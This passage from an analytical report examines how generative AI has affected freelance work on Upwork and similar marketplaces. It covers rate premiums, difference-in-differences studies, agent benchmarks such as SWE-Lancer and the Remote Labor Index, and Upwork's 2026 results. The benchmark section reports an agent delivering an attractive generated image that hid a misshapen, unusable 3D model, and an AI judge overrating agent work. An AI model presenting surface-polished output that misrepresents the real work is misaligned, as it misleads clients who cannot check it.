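The 1.5% gap in hourly rates is much smaller than the gaps Upwork has reported elsewhere. In June 2025, Upwork reported that freelancers doing AI-related work received "more than a 40% rate premium per hour". A year later, its *Future Workforce Index 2026* (Brett and Liu, 2026) put the difference at 34%. Liu worked on both the index and the study with OpenAI, but the study doesn't discuss why the figures differ.

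Higher pay in the fields where AI specialists work may account for only about a quarter of the difference. Upwork doesn't mention adjusting for occupation in either claim, so the fair comparison is with the study's unadjusted gap of 9%. Something besides the mix of postings must explain the further 23% increase needed to get from 9% to 34% (1.34 ÷ 1.09 = 1.23), or the further 28% needed to reach 40%.

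Differences between fields could matter more in paid work than in postings, because a machine-learning engineer on a long contract may count many times in an average of hourly earnings, while the study counts the posting once. Kelly Monahan, then head of Upwork's research institute, said in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) that the higher earnings typically went to people who already had experience in the field, such as machine-learning experts who had added generative AI to their work. These people probably charged high rates already.

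Posted and earned rates can also differ. The study records an advertised range of $20 to $40 an hour as $30, whether the freelancer ends up earning $22 or $40. Suppose freelancers on ordinary postings earn the midpoint, $30. AI-related postings would have an average midpoint of $32.70, 9% higher, but freelancers would have to earn $40.20 on them to produce a 34% gap. They would usually have to earn well above the midpoint while other freelancers didn't. That is possible if AI skills are scarce, but bargaining alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

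The most important difference may be that the study compares postings, whereas Upwork's 34% compares freelancers who do AI work with those who don't use AI. Suppose ten experienced designers charge $50 an hour and ten beginners charge $30, and nobody changes their rate for AI work. If six of the experienced designers and two of the beginners take AI jobs, the AI group averages $45 an hour and the other group about $36.67. That 23% gap comes entirely from the larger share of experienced designers in the AI group. Differences in where freelancers live could have the same effect.

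Together, these differences could easily turn a 1.5% gap into one of 34% or 40%, so all three figures may be correct. Upwork's figures show that people who do AI work tend to be well paid, but not that a web developer who starts taking AI projects can charge a third more. The study suggests that clients who post such projects offer roughly the usual rate. A better test would compare the rates that the same freelancer agreed to for AI-related and other contracts in the same month.

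The two premiums don't show a reliable trend either. The fall from over 40% to 34% might mean that AI skills are becoming more common, but the two figures may use different comparison groups. The earlier one compares AI freelancers with those doing work unrelated to AI, and the later one compares them with those "not incorporating AI".

Earnings also vary widely within AI work. Earnings from simple tasks, such as drafting a social-media post with AI, fell by 28% in a year, while freelancers doing more complex AI work earned 45% more, according to HRD's *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*. These are changes in earnings, not hourly rates, so some of the difference may again come from how much work people got. The 34% premium is an average that includes both freelancers who draft posts and those who rebuild a company's workflow, so it probably isn't accurate for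 either group.

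## Before-and-after studies of ChatGPT's effect on freelancers

Chin and colleagues' comparisons start in 2023, too late to show what happened when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Other researchers, who have data from before and after that date, agree that writing and translation lost work relative to other freelance fields, but disagree about web development. The newest study also argues that AI is making freelancers in exposed fields interchangeable, so that price matters more and skill matters less, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for lost work.

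### How the method works

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. In this invented example, writing is the affected group and data entry is the comparison group.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing postings | 1,000 | 720 | −28% |
| Data entry postings | 500 | 450 | −10% |
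| Writing postings if they had followed data entry | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |

Writing lost 280 postings, but data entry shrank too. Assuming writing would also have shrunk by 10% without ChatGPT, it would have had 900 postings instead of 720. The estimated effect is a loss of 180 postings, or 20% of 900.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't observe a 2023 without ChatGPT, so they check whether the groups followed the same trend before its release. If clients were already replacing articles with videos, and writing would have fallen to 800 postings anyway, ChatGPT would account for only 80 of the lost postings.

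The comparison group also has to be unaffected by ChatGPT. If ChatGPT reduced data entry too, the method would understate the loss in writing. If clients put the money they saved on writing into data entry, the method would overstate the loss, because it would treat the extra data entry as normal growth that writing should have matched.

A relative loss can occur even when postings don't fall. If data entry postings had grown by 25% and writing postings had stayed at 1,000, the estimate would be the same 20% relative loss.

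### Upwork freelancers from 2021 to 2026

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the longest series so far, covering 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang collected every searchable profile in March 2026 and kept the freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022.

The researchers scored each field's exposure to AI on a scale instead of sorting fields into two groups. A field's score is the share of its tasks that could be done at least twice as fast with a language model alone, without lowering quality. Translation scores highest, and audio production scores zero. After ChatGPT's launch, contracts fell by 7.0% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

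These percentages probably understate the loss. Freelancers started no contracts in just over half of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count before taking logs. For someone who would otherwise have had two contracts, a 7% fall in "contracts plus one" means losing 0.21 contracts, or about 10%.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know which parts of a profile predict who gets work. They sorted the information into four blocks: how freelancers present themselves (such as their title, description and skill tags), their credentials, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. For each quarter, they used a statistical model to predict every freelancer's contracts from these blocks, representing the text with embeddings. They then calculated how much each block contributed to the prediction.

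A block's contribution can depend on which blocks the model already includes, so the researchers averaged it over every possible order of adding the blocks. These averages are called Shapley values. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are two blocks, reputation and hourly rate, and that the average freelancer gets 2 contracts. Adding reputation alone raises one freelancer's prediction to 2.6, adding the rate alone raises it to 2.2, and adding both raises it to 3. Reputation adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.7. The rate's contribution is 0.3, and the two add up to the full difference of 1 between this freelancer's prediction and the average freelancer's 2 contracts.

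After ChatGPT launched, the contributions of the three blocks about skill and reputation fell by a combined 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the changes were −10.1% and +1.8%, so the effects were still growing more than three years after the launch.

The figures measure amounts of predicted demand, not weights, so the 7.8% fall for skill doesn't mean that clients care 7.8% less about it. The four contributions have to add up to the model's prediction, so when contracts fell by about 7%, the contributions had to fall by about as much in total. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, but they put more emphasis on how the fall is distributed, with similar falls in all three skill blocks and a rise for price.

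Even that distribution could arise without any change in how clients choose, because a profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients needed fewer translators but chose among them as before, a translator's job title, languages degree and past translation contracts would all come to predict fewer contracts. An hourly rate is a poor indicator of whether someone is a translator, so its contribution wouldn't have to fall. It could even rise if translators charge less than average and a low rate had become less of a disadvantage across Upwork.

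Another weakness is that the model uses a single snapshot of profiles from 2026 to explain contracts from 2021, so it treats a course finished in 2025 as if clients could have seen it four years earlier. Siddiq and Zhang rebuilt each freelancer's reputation quarter by quarter from dated contracts and reviews. They also found that current rates correlate closely (0.85) with what freelancers charged before ChatGPT. Profile descriptions and skill tags are less reliable because freelancers can easily rewrite them.

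The sample leaves out closed accounts, so if the translators who lost the most work left Upwork, the real fall was larger. It also leaves out anyone who joined after 2022, so it can't show how much work went to newcomers.

Some of the exposure scores look wrong for 2026. Graphic design scores zero, although image generators can do some of it. Full-stack web development scores 0.05 and front-end development 0.31, while translation scores 0.80. Some work that AI affects is therefore counted as less exposed, which probably hides part of the effect.

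### What the earlier studies found

Several earlier studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's launch. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed the jobs and earnings of about 80,000 freelancers. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted clients' postings, as did *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Internet Institute publicised. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) looked at translators and web developers, and *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Jin Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) counted both postings and bids.

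| Study | Marketplace and period | Affected work | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | Writing, editing and proofreading | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, Jul 2021–Jul 2023 | Writing and coding; image work | Data entry, video and audio | Writing and coding postings −21%, image postings −17% |
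| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, Jan 2021–Sep 2023 | 12 substitutable groups of skills, mostly writing and translation | 45 groups that language models help little with | Postings −24% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Unnamed, May 2022–Oct 2023 | Translation; web development | Construction design | Translation jobs −9.0%, web development jobs +6.4% |
| Jin Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, Sep 2021–Aug 2023 | 917 of 1,083 groups of skills, those with higher AI exposure | The remaining groups, with lower exposure | Postings about −20% |

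Hui and colleagues' 2% can't be compared directly with falls of 20% or more, because it is on a different scale. Their average freelancer started a job once every two to three months, so they used a formula similar to a logarithm that can handle months without a job. On that scale, going from no job to one counts as 0.88, so the reported 2%, a fall of 0.02, is like losing one job a month for every 44 freelancers. Those 44 would normally start 15 to 22 jobs a month, so the loss is about 5% to 7%. Hui and colleagues also report that the chance of starting any job in a given month fell by roughly a tenth.

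The choice of comparison group also matters. The working paper *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) gives average postings for each field before and after ChatGPT's launch, so readers can recalculate the results with other comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Writing | Software, app and web development |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry, video and audio together (as published) | −30% | −21% |
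| Data entry alone | −22% | −11% |
| Video alone, or audio alone | −34% | −25% |

Writing loses more than a fifth of its postings whichever comparison group is used, but the estimated loss in software is more than twice as large with one group as with another. It isn't obvious which group is best, because data entry may itself have lost work to AI, and video may have been growing for reasons unrelated to AI. The published estimate weights audio and data entry equally, although audio has about 1% of postings and data entry has nearly 9%.

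Jin Liu and colleagues found a similar result, but they probably studied the same marketplace as Demirci and colleagues, so it may not be independent confirmation. Neither team names its marketplace, but Demirci and colleagues found 2,712 skill tags on theirs, and Jin Liu and colleagues found 2,719 over nearly the same two years.

In Teutloff and colleagues' data, postings for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to postings for unaffected skills, mostly because the latter grew by 17%. The researchers subtracted 17 from 24 and reported that postings for substitutable skills fell by 7%. But percentage changes multiply, so about 89% of the original postings remained (1.17 × 0.76), a fall of 11%.

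Teutloff and colleagues found that postings for "About us" pages fell by 59% relative to unaffected work, while those for blog writing fell by 20%. The decline was clearest in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. Postings for complementary skills showed no clear change as a group, although those for AI chatbot work nearly tripled.

### Did web developers gain or lose?

Qiao and colleagues found that web developers' earnings rose 66.5% and their jobs rose 6.4%, while Demirci and colleagues found that postings for software, apps and websites fell 21%. Part of the contradiction comes from how to read the 66.5%. The web developers in Qiao and colleagues' data took no web development job in about four-fifths of the months, so the calculation must have added a number to the zeros before taking the logarithm.

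If the researchers added $1 to earnings before taking logarithms, as is common, going from nothing to $1,000 counts as a gain of 6.9, ten times as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. The average gain of 0.51 could then mean that seven more developers in a hundred found a $1,000 job in a given month. The 6.4% rise in jobs could mean almost the same thing, with about nine more in a hundred finding a job.

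Web developers' gain is also measured relative to construction designers. If rising interest rates reduced building projects in 2023, construction designers would have lost work, and web developers would seem to have gained even if nothing had changed for them. Qiao and colleagues also followed only people who had found work before ChatGPT's release, and established developers can win more jobs even while clients post fewer.

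Teutloff and colleagues' results fall somewhere between the two. They treated most programming as complementary to AI and found no clear overall change in complementary work. But JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of websites, were among the programming skills that did worst.

In Qiao and colleagues' theory, a field can gain from AI first and lose later. AI lowers freelancers' costs but also takes over some of the demand for their work. Improvements in AI help freelancers up to what the researchers call an inflection point, and hurt them after it. They looked at about a dozen fields after ChatGPT's launch and again after GPT-4's, and none went from losing to gaining. This fits the theory, but two releases less than four months apart are a limited test. Web development's large loss of share on Upwork between early 2025 and early 2026 would fit the field reaching its inflection point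 later, but a loss of share can't confirm that.

### Moving to other work

Yiu and colleagues (2024) found that freelancers had changed how they position themselves in the market, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a 2025 paper. The paper also reports that some workers left the platform as demand fell.

Jin Liu and colleagues found that freelancers shifted their bids towards programming after ChatGPT's launch, especially those who had mostly bid on exposed work. Freelancers with high ratings and high earnings per bid shifted the most. Bids in exposed fields fell less than postings did, so competition for each remaining job increased.

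These moves between fields make it harder to estimate how much income freelancers lost. Qiao and colleagues found that translators' earnings fell by 29.7%, but they counted only jobs in a freelancer's main field. A translator who lost $500 of translation work and earned $500 from editing instead would count as having lost $500.

### Are freelancers becoming interchangeable?

Siddiq and Zhang think AI is "commoditizing" freelance work, meaning that clients increasingly see freelancers' work as interchangeable and choose by price. Experiments give the idea some support, since AI tools improved the work of less skilled people more than that of experts. If clients expect AI to narrow the gap between freelancers in the same way, they have less reason to pay more for the best ones.

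If freelancers are becoming interchangeable, those with strong profiles should lose their lead faster in exposed fields, and work should move towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang tested both predictions. They split the sample in half by how much people's profiles had raised their predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters. Work also shifted towards freelancers with lower rates, by 7.9% in the last four quarters and by 3.2% overall, though the overall shift could be due to chance.

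In another, less encouraging test, they shuffled the exposure scores at random among the 102 kinds of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. If AI exposure explains the results, few shuffles should produce effects as large as the real ones, but 35% did for strong profiles and 41% for prices. For the last four quarters, the figures were 17% and 12%. The sample has nearly 50,000 freelancers but only 102 kinds of work, so unrelated changes in a few large fields can look like an effect of AI. The pattern may still be real, because only 4.4% of shuffles matched both effects at once, and only 0.5% did for the last four quarters.

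Missing accounts could also have narrowed the lead. If weaker translators were more likely to close their accounts, the ones who stayed would make the weaker half look better than it had been. But Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave, which could have the opposite effect.

Hui and colleagues' results point in the same direction as Siddiq and Zhang's. They measured quality by past jobs, past earnings, client ratings and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, among other things, and found no sign that higher quality protected freelancers. They also found evidence that top freelancers lost more, but call it "suggestive" because many of the individual estimates could be due to chance. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary for general readers, they omit this caution and write that high-skill freelancers are "disproportionately affected". Some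 of the difference between top freelancers and others may be unavoidable, since a freelancer who rarely gets work has few jobs to lose.

Job postings give less support to the idea that clients think AI has made freelancers interchangeable, since such clients would presumably ask for less experience. Teutloff and colleagues found that postings for substitutable skills fell by similar amounts whether clients wanted novices or experienced freelancers. For complementary skills, only postings for novices clearly fell, by about 15%. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in fields exposed to AI were more complex and better paid, which suggests that clients still hire freelancers for work where skill matters.

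But both of those studies end in 2023, and the effects Siddiq and Zhang found are largest in 2025 and early 2026, when AI was much more capable. Clients may have started to care more about price after 2023. A better test would look at who applied for each job and whether clients now pick the cheapest applicant more often.

### The end of the pandemic boom

Online freelancing grew during the pandemic, and ChatGPT came out as that boom was fading and interest rates were rising. Some of the fall in work exposed to ChatGPT could have been a return to normal. In Demirci and colleagues' data, average postings in the comparison fields fell by about 12% after the launch, so writing postings would probably have fallen somewhat even without ChatGPT.

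Difference-in-differences removes any decline that affects both groups equally. The end of the pandemic boom would bias the estimate only if writing shrank more than other work for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because it had grown more during the boom.

In response, the researchers point out that the affected and comparison groups had followed mostly similar trends before ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues also repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on 30 May 2022 and found no effect, so the decline in substitutable work doesn't seem to have started by then. They also found that traffic to the marketplace's website stayed about the same around the real launch.

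Hui and colleagues compared freelancers' results with results from the same months a year earlier, to rule out seasonal changes. They also studied the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out between April and July 2022. Designers and artists had nearly the same losses after those releases as writers had after ChatGPT. A single economic downturn wouldn't easily explain losses in two fields that followed different launches.

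The pattern of declines also fits AI better than a general slump. Teutloff and colleagues found that translation work fell more for Western European languages than for Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well. Demirci and colleagues found that job postings fell more in fields that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT".

These checks are better at ruling out a decline that began before ChatGPT than at ruling out a shock that came at the same time. If companies cut their marketing budgets that winter, for example, they would have bought fewer blog posts, and the earlier data would show no sign of it. None of the studies' data begin before 2021, so they can't show whether writing work had grown unusually fast in 2020. The Online Labour Index, which supplied Teutloff and colleagues' data, has tracked new postings since January 2017 and might show whether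 it had.

Siddiq and Zhang's longer series makes the pandemic an even less likely explanation, because the gap was still widening in 2025, long after the boom had ended. But more things besides AI change over a longer period, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to AI. There are similar doubts about AI's effect on employees. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers.

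### Why shares can give a different answer

Like Chin and colleagues, these studies found that writing has done badly and that results in other fields are mixed, as in the comparison of 63 subcategories. But these studies estimate losses against a comparison group, while Chin and colleagues mostly report shares of all postings, and the two methods can give opposite impressions of the same field.

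In Demirci and colleagues' data, graphic design's share of postings rose from 22.2% to 24.3% after image generators came out, but the researchers estimate that the generators reduced graphic design postings by 18%. Both can be true if other fields shrank faster. The calculations also weight countries differently, because the share counts every posting equally while the estimate gives each of 61 countries equal influence. On Upwork, graphic design's share barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026, which doesn't rule out a loss caused by AI.

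The two approaches also give very different estimates of the decline in writing work. By the earlier estimate, content writing lost roughly 60% of its share of Upwork postings between early 2023 and early 2025. Siddiq and Zhang's results imply a fall of only about 7% in "contracts plus one" for writers in the year to March 2026, relative to unexposed work. Their method fits one straight line through all fields, so it can miss an especially steep fall in one of them. They also follow only people who still have an account. If half of the writers leave a shrinking market, the others can keep most of their work even though clients post half as many jobs.

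## Tests of AI agents on paid freelance jobs

Chin and colleagues think their results suggest "a continuing role" for freelancers who deliver finished work. Whether that role continues depends partly on how much of this work AI agents can do without step-by-step direction. In a test built from real freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5% to a professional standard in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. The study's data end before most of that rise, so they mainly show what clients hired freelancers for when agents still failed almost all such projects.

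### Software jobs in SWE-Lancer

OpenAI researchers released SWE-Lancer, an early test of this kind, in 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, with total payouts of over $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of research on agents, describes two kinds of task in SWE-Lancer. In one, the model writes code for jobs ranging from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000. In the other, it acts as the manager and picks the best of several technical proposals.

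The code has to pass end-to-end tests, which run the software much as a user would. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. For the management tasks, the right answer is the proposal that the original manager picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. Together, the tasks it passed were worth about $403,000.

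That total overstates how much freelance work the model could do, because it includes tasks for which the model only chose a proposal. Those tasks are also easier to get right by luck, since a random choice among four proposals would be correct a quarter of the time, while random code would almost never pass.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a much newer model, lists results from six coding tests, but not SWE-Lancer. Automatic tests also suit software better than most other freelance work, because no program can reliably decide whether a client would accept a logo or an advertisement.

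### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI. It covers fields such as design, video, audio, architecture, 3D modelling, data analysis and web apps. Many of these kinds of work are common on Upwork but rare in ChatGPT use, so the index is more relevant to the study than SWE-Lancer is.

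The projects came from 358 Upwork freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the files they worked from, the finished work, and the time and cost of each project. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very large.

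Three reviewers compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that a majority of reviewers pass.

The table shows how the scores have changed. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from Anthropic's comparison of its own Claude models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

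| Agent or model | When | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before mid-2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

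Small differences between models, such as the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, mean little. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be luck. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on its score would be about six percentage points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out Fable 5.2's result as evidence that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible for AI.

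Some of the earlier rise came from better test conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also worked with a second agent that criticised each draft and asked for changes. The rise in scores therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, although clients can also pay for a bigger budget and a second agent.

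The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 kinds of work, and its projects weren't chosen to match the mix of jobs that clients post, so the 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of the work on Upwork. The standard is also high, because the freelancer's version was of professional quality. Another freelancer given the same brief might fail to meet it, so people wouldn't necessarily score 100%.

### From a floor plan to a verdict

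One client in the index wanted to redesign a bathroom and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. The client supplied 12 files, including a scan of the official property plan, as well as site photos and measurements.

In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours to work on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, including some for 3D modelling. A second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted it or the budget ran out.

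GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have been pleased. But a generated picture doesn't have to match the room's measurements, so she could order a bath that doesn't fit.

Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three AI models tested. Its work still failed, because the Center for AI Safety concluded that no client would accept it as finished.

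Another client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier AI attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs were crude. In both projects, someone had to know what to look for to see the problem.

The Center for AI Safety ran into the same difficulty when it tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge. The judge's pass rate was about right for the earlier models the team had used to calibrate it. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and people passed 8.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a reviewer had to open the 3D file and inspect the room, and the judge couldn't use the software reliably enough to do that.

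Many clients can't use 3D software, so some will accept work that a professional would reject. The freelancer loses the job anyway, and the client may not discover the mistake until the builder arrives. Other clients will pay someone to check the work, which creates some new work for people with the right skills.

### When it pays to try an agent first

Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200, the median price in the index, but tries an agent first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. The agent has a 41.3% chance of success, so she avoids an average of $82.60 in fees. Trying the agent therefore saves money if the attempt and the time she spends checking it cost less than that.

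The limit would have been $5 at the 2.5% success rate of October 2025 and $31.60 at Fable 5's 15.8%, well below the $150 that Fable 5 could spend on each project in the test. Lower prices make an attempt more attractive even if the models don't improve, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced price cuts along with the new model.

This calculation assumes that the client can tell whether the work is good and that the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. The limit on the cost of an attempt rises with the project's price, and would be about $261 for a project at the average price of $632.60.

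Larger jobs don't seem to be harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates in the mid-2026 tests did not fall as the time a freelancer needed went up. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. So the larger budgets and longer hours of AI-related projects on Upwork don't show that this work is safe from automation.

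### What the tests leave out

Freelancers often have to find out what the client wants, but the agents in the Remote Labor Index get one brief and a folder of files. The index excludes work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

Accounts differ somewhat on how clear the Remote Labor Index's briefs are. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes them as underspecified compared with those in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. In GDPval, human raters preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases, while the best agent in the first Remote Labor Index results passed 2.5% of projects. Clearer instructions may explain part of that gap, though the two tests also cover different work.

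But Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) describes the tasks in both tests as well defined and fairly self-contained, and argues that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work. Both descriptions can be right, because a brief may leave a lot to the freelancer's judgment even when the folder contains every file they need. Selecting complete and reproducible projects probably also removed many of the most confusing ones.

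A large part of the AI-related work on Upwork requires access to a client's systems, which makes it hard to turn into a test that anyone can repeat. Giving an AI agent a folder of files is a poor substitute for that access. For example, someone connecting a chatbot to a shop's orders needs passwords, permission to change things and a way to test the chatbot without charging real customers. They also have to find out why an order shows up twice, and the answer may depend on something only one employee remembers.

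Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to include more of this missing context by testing agents on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the criteria Epoch uses to judge its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including two newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One institute's tasks can't represent freelance work in general, but the results suggest that agents still have trouble when the information they need isn't all in one place.

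The tests also leave out realistic revisions. A second agent can request changes that follow from the brief, but it can't reproduce how clients often change their minds after seeing the first version. An agent also can't take responsibility for the result. A client can refuse to release the money in escrow or leave a poor review if a freelancer's work is bad, but she still pays for an agent's failed attempt. The index's measure of cost savings ignores this loss, because it counts a failed project as saving nothing even though the client has spent up to $150 and still needs a freelancer.

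### What the tests may understate

Grading a whole project as pass or fail can hide a lot of useful work. Suppose an advertising video takes a freelancer ten hours, and an agent does eight hours' worth of the animation well but gets the final scene wrong. The project fails, but the client could keep the good part and hire someone for the remaining two hours. If that happened with every video, the agent would have an automation rate of zero but still cut the demand for freelance hours by 80%.

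Actual savings would usually be smaller, because the freelancer has to understand the agent's files before fixing them. This is the handover cost in Demirer and colleagues' model of how firms divide work. If the freelancer needs four hours to understand the animation files and two to finish the video, the client saves four hours instead of eight. If the files are bad enough, it is faster to start again.

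Upwork's own benchmark, *UpBench* (2025), is designed to allow for cooperation between people and agents, and expert freelancers helped create it. Tests with human help can show whether a project that an agent fails alone is nearly finished or useless, but they have to include the cost of the helper's time. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 jobs worth $200 each, and an expert then spends an hour, at $40, on each of the other 60. The help costs $2,400. If 20 of those jobs then pass, the client avoids paying freelancers $4,000 for them and saves $1,600 overall. If only ten pass, she avoids paying just $2,000, so hiring freelancers for all 60 would have been cheaper.

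Freelancers can use agents as well. A freelancer who uses one to finish a ten-hour job in three hours may still charge the old price, at least until competitors lower theirs. The client's posting would look the same, so Upwork's count of postings would not show the change.

### What this means for the study's data

Until about June 2026, when the study's data end, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.2%, or one project in 24. So for most of the period the study covers, clients who wanted a finished video or a 3D model had little choice but to involve a person.

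This supports Chin and colleagues' explanation of why technical and visual work held up better than writing. It also makes their "continuing role" for freelancers less certain, because the AI limitations that may have protected this work are now much smaller. They describe their comparison of tasks from 2023 to 2025 as a baseline for studying how agents may change what clients buy. It is better suited to that than to predicting what clients will want in 2027.

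Freelance work won't necessarily fall as quickly as the agents' scores have risen. Clients have to learn what agents can do, and many will prefer a person they can question. They may also order more work if it becomes cheaper. But writing jobs dropped soon after ChatGPT's launch, which shows that freelance clients can change their habits within months, and the newest agents became available to them only in November.

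Upwork's postings from late 2026 and 2027 could show whether this is happening again. Researchers could rank the 23 kinds of work in the index by how often agents succeed at them, then check whether those with the highest success rates lose the most postings. Success rates would be a better measure of what AI can replace than how often people bring up a kind of work in ChatGPT. The ranking would be rough, though, unless the index added more projects, because it has only about ten for each kind of work.

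## Company accounts and the total amount of freelance work

Chin and colleagues reported each kind of work's share of Upwork's postings, but not the total number of postings. Upwork is a listed company, so its quarterly results provide some of the missing information. In the third quarter of 2026, clients spent about 10% less through Upwork than a year earlier. Spending on freelancers with AI skills grew fast, but the increase made up for only about a quarter of the fall in other spending. Upwork's rival Fiverr shrank even more. Both companies blame automation and changes in internet search, but the effects of the two can't be fully separated using the companies' published figures.

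### Upwork's results in 2026

Upwork's broadest measure is gross services volume (GSV), the total that clients spend through the company, including its fees. In its second-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported GSV of $966.4 million, 3.6% less than a year earlier. The half-year totals in the same release imply that GSV fell by only 0.2% in the first quarter. In its remarks on the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported GSV of $914 million, about 10% less than the $1.02 billion that Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives for the same quarter of 2025.

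| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSV | $966.4 million | −3.6% | $914 million | about −10% |
| Revenue | $191.7 million | −2% | $185.6 million | −8% |
| Active clients | 763,000 | −4% | about 717,000 | about −10% |
| GSV per active client, over 12 months | $5,230 | +5% | $5,418 | +8% |

The figure of 717,000 clients is an estimate from Upwork's other figures. In the year to June 2026, 763,000 clients spent an average of $5,230 each, or $3.99 billion in total. Replacing spending from the third quarter of 2025 with spending from the third quarter of 2026 lowers the total to about $3.88 billion. Dividing that by the new average of $5,418 per client gives about 717,000 clients. A year earlier, Upwork had 794,000 (Upwork, 2025).

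The number of active clients is slow to reflect changes, because a client who last paid a freelancer in August 2025 still counted as active in June 2026. Even so, Upwork seems to have lost about 46,000 clients in the third quarter, after losing 31,000 over the previous three quarters.

Revenue fell less than GSV because Upwork kept 20.3% of what clients spent, up from 19.8% a year earlier. The rest, a rough measure of what reached freelancers, fell by about 11%, from $818 million to $728 million.

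### Fewer clients who spend more on average

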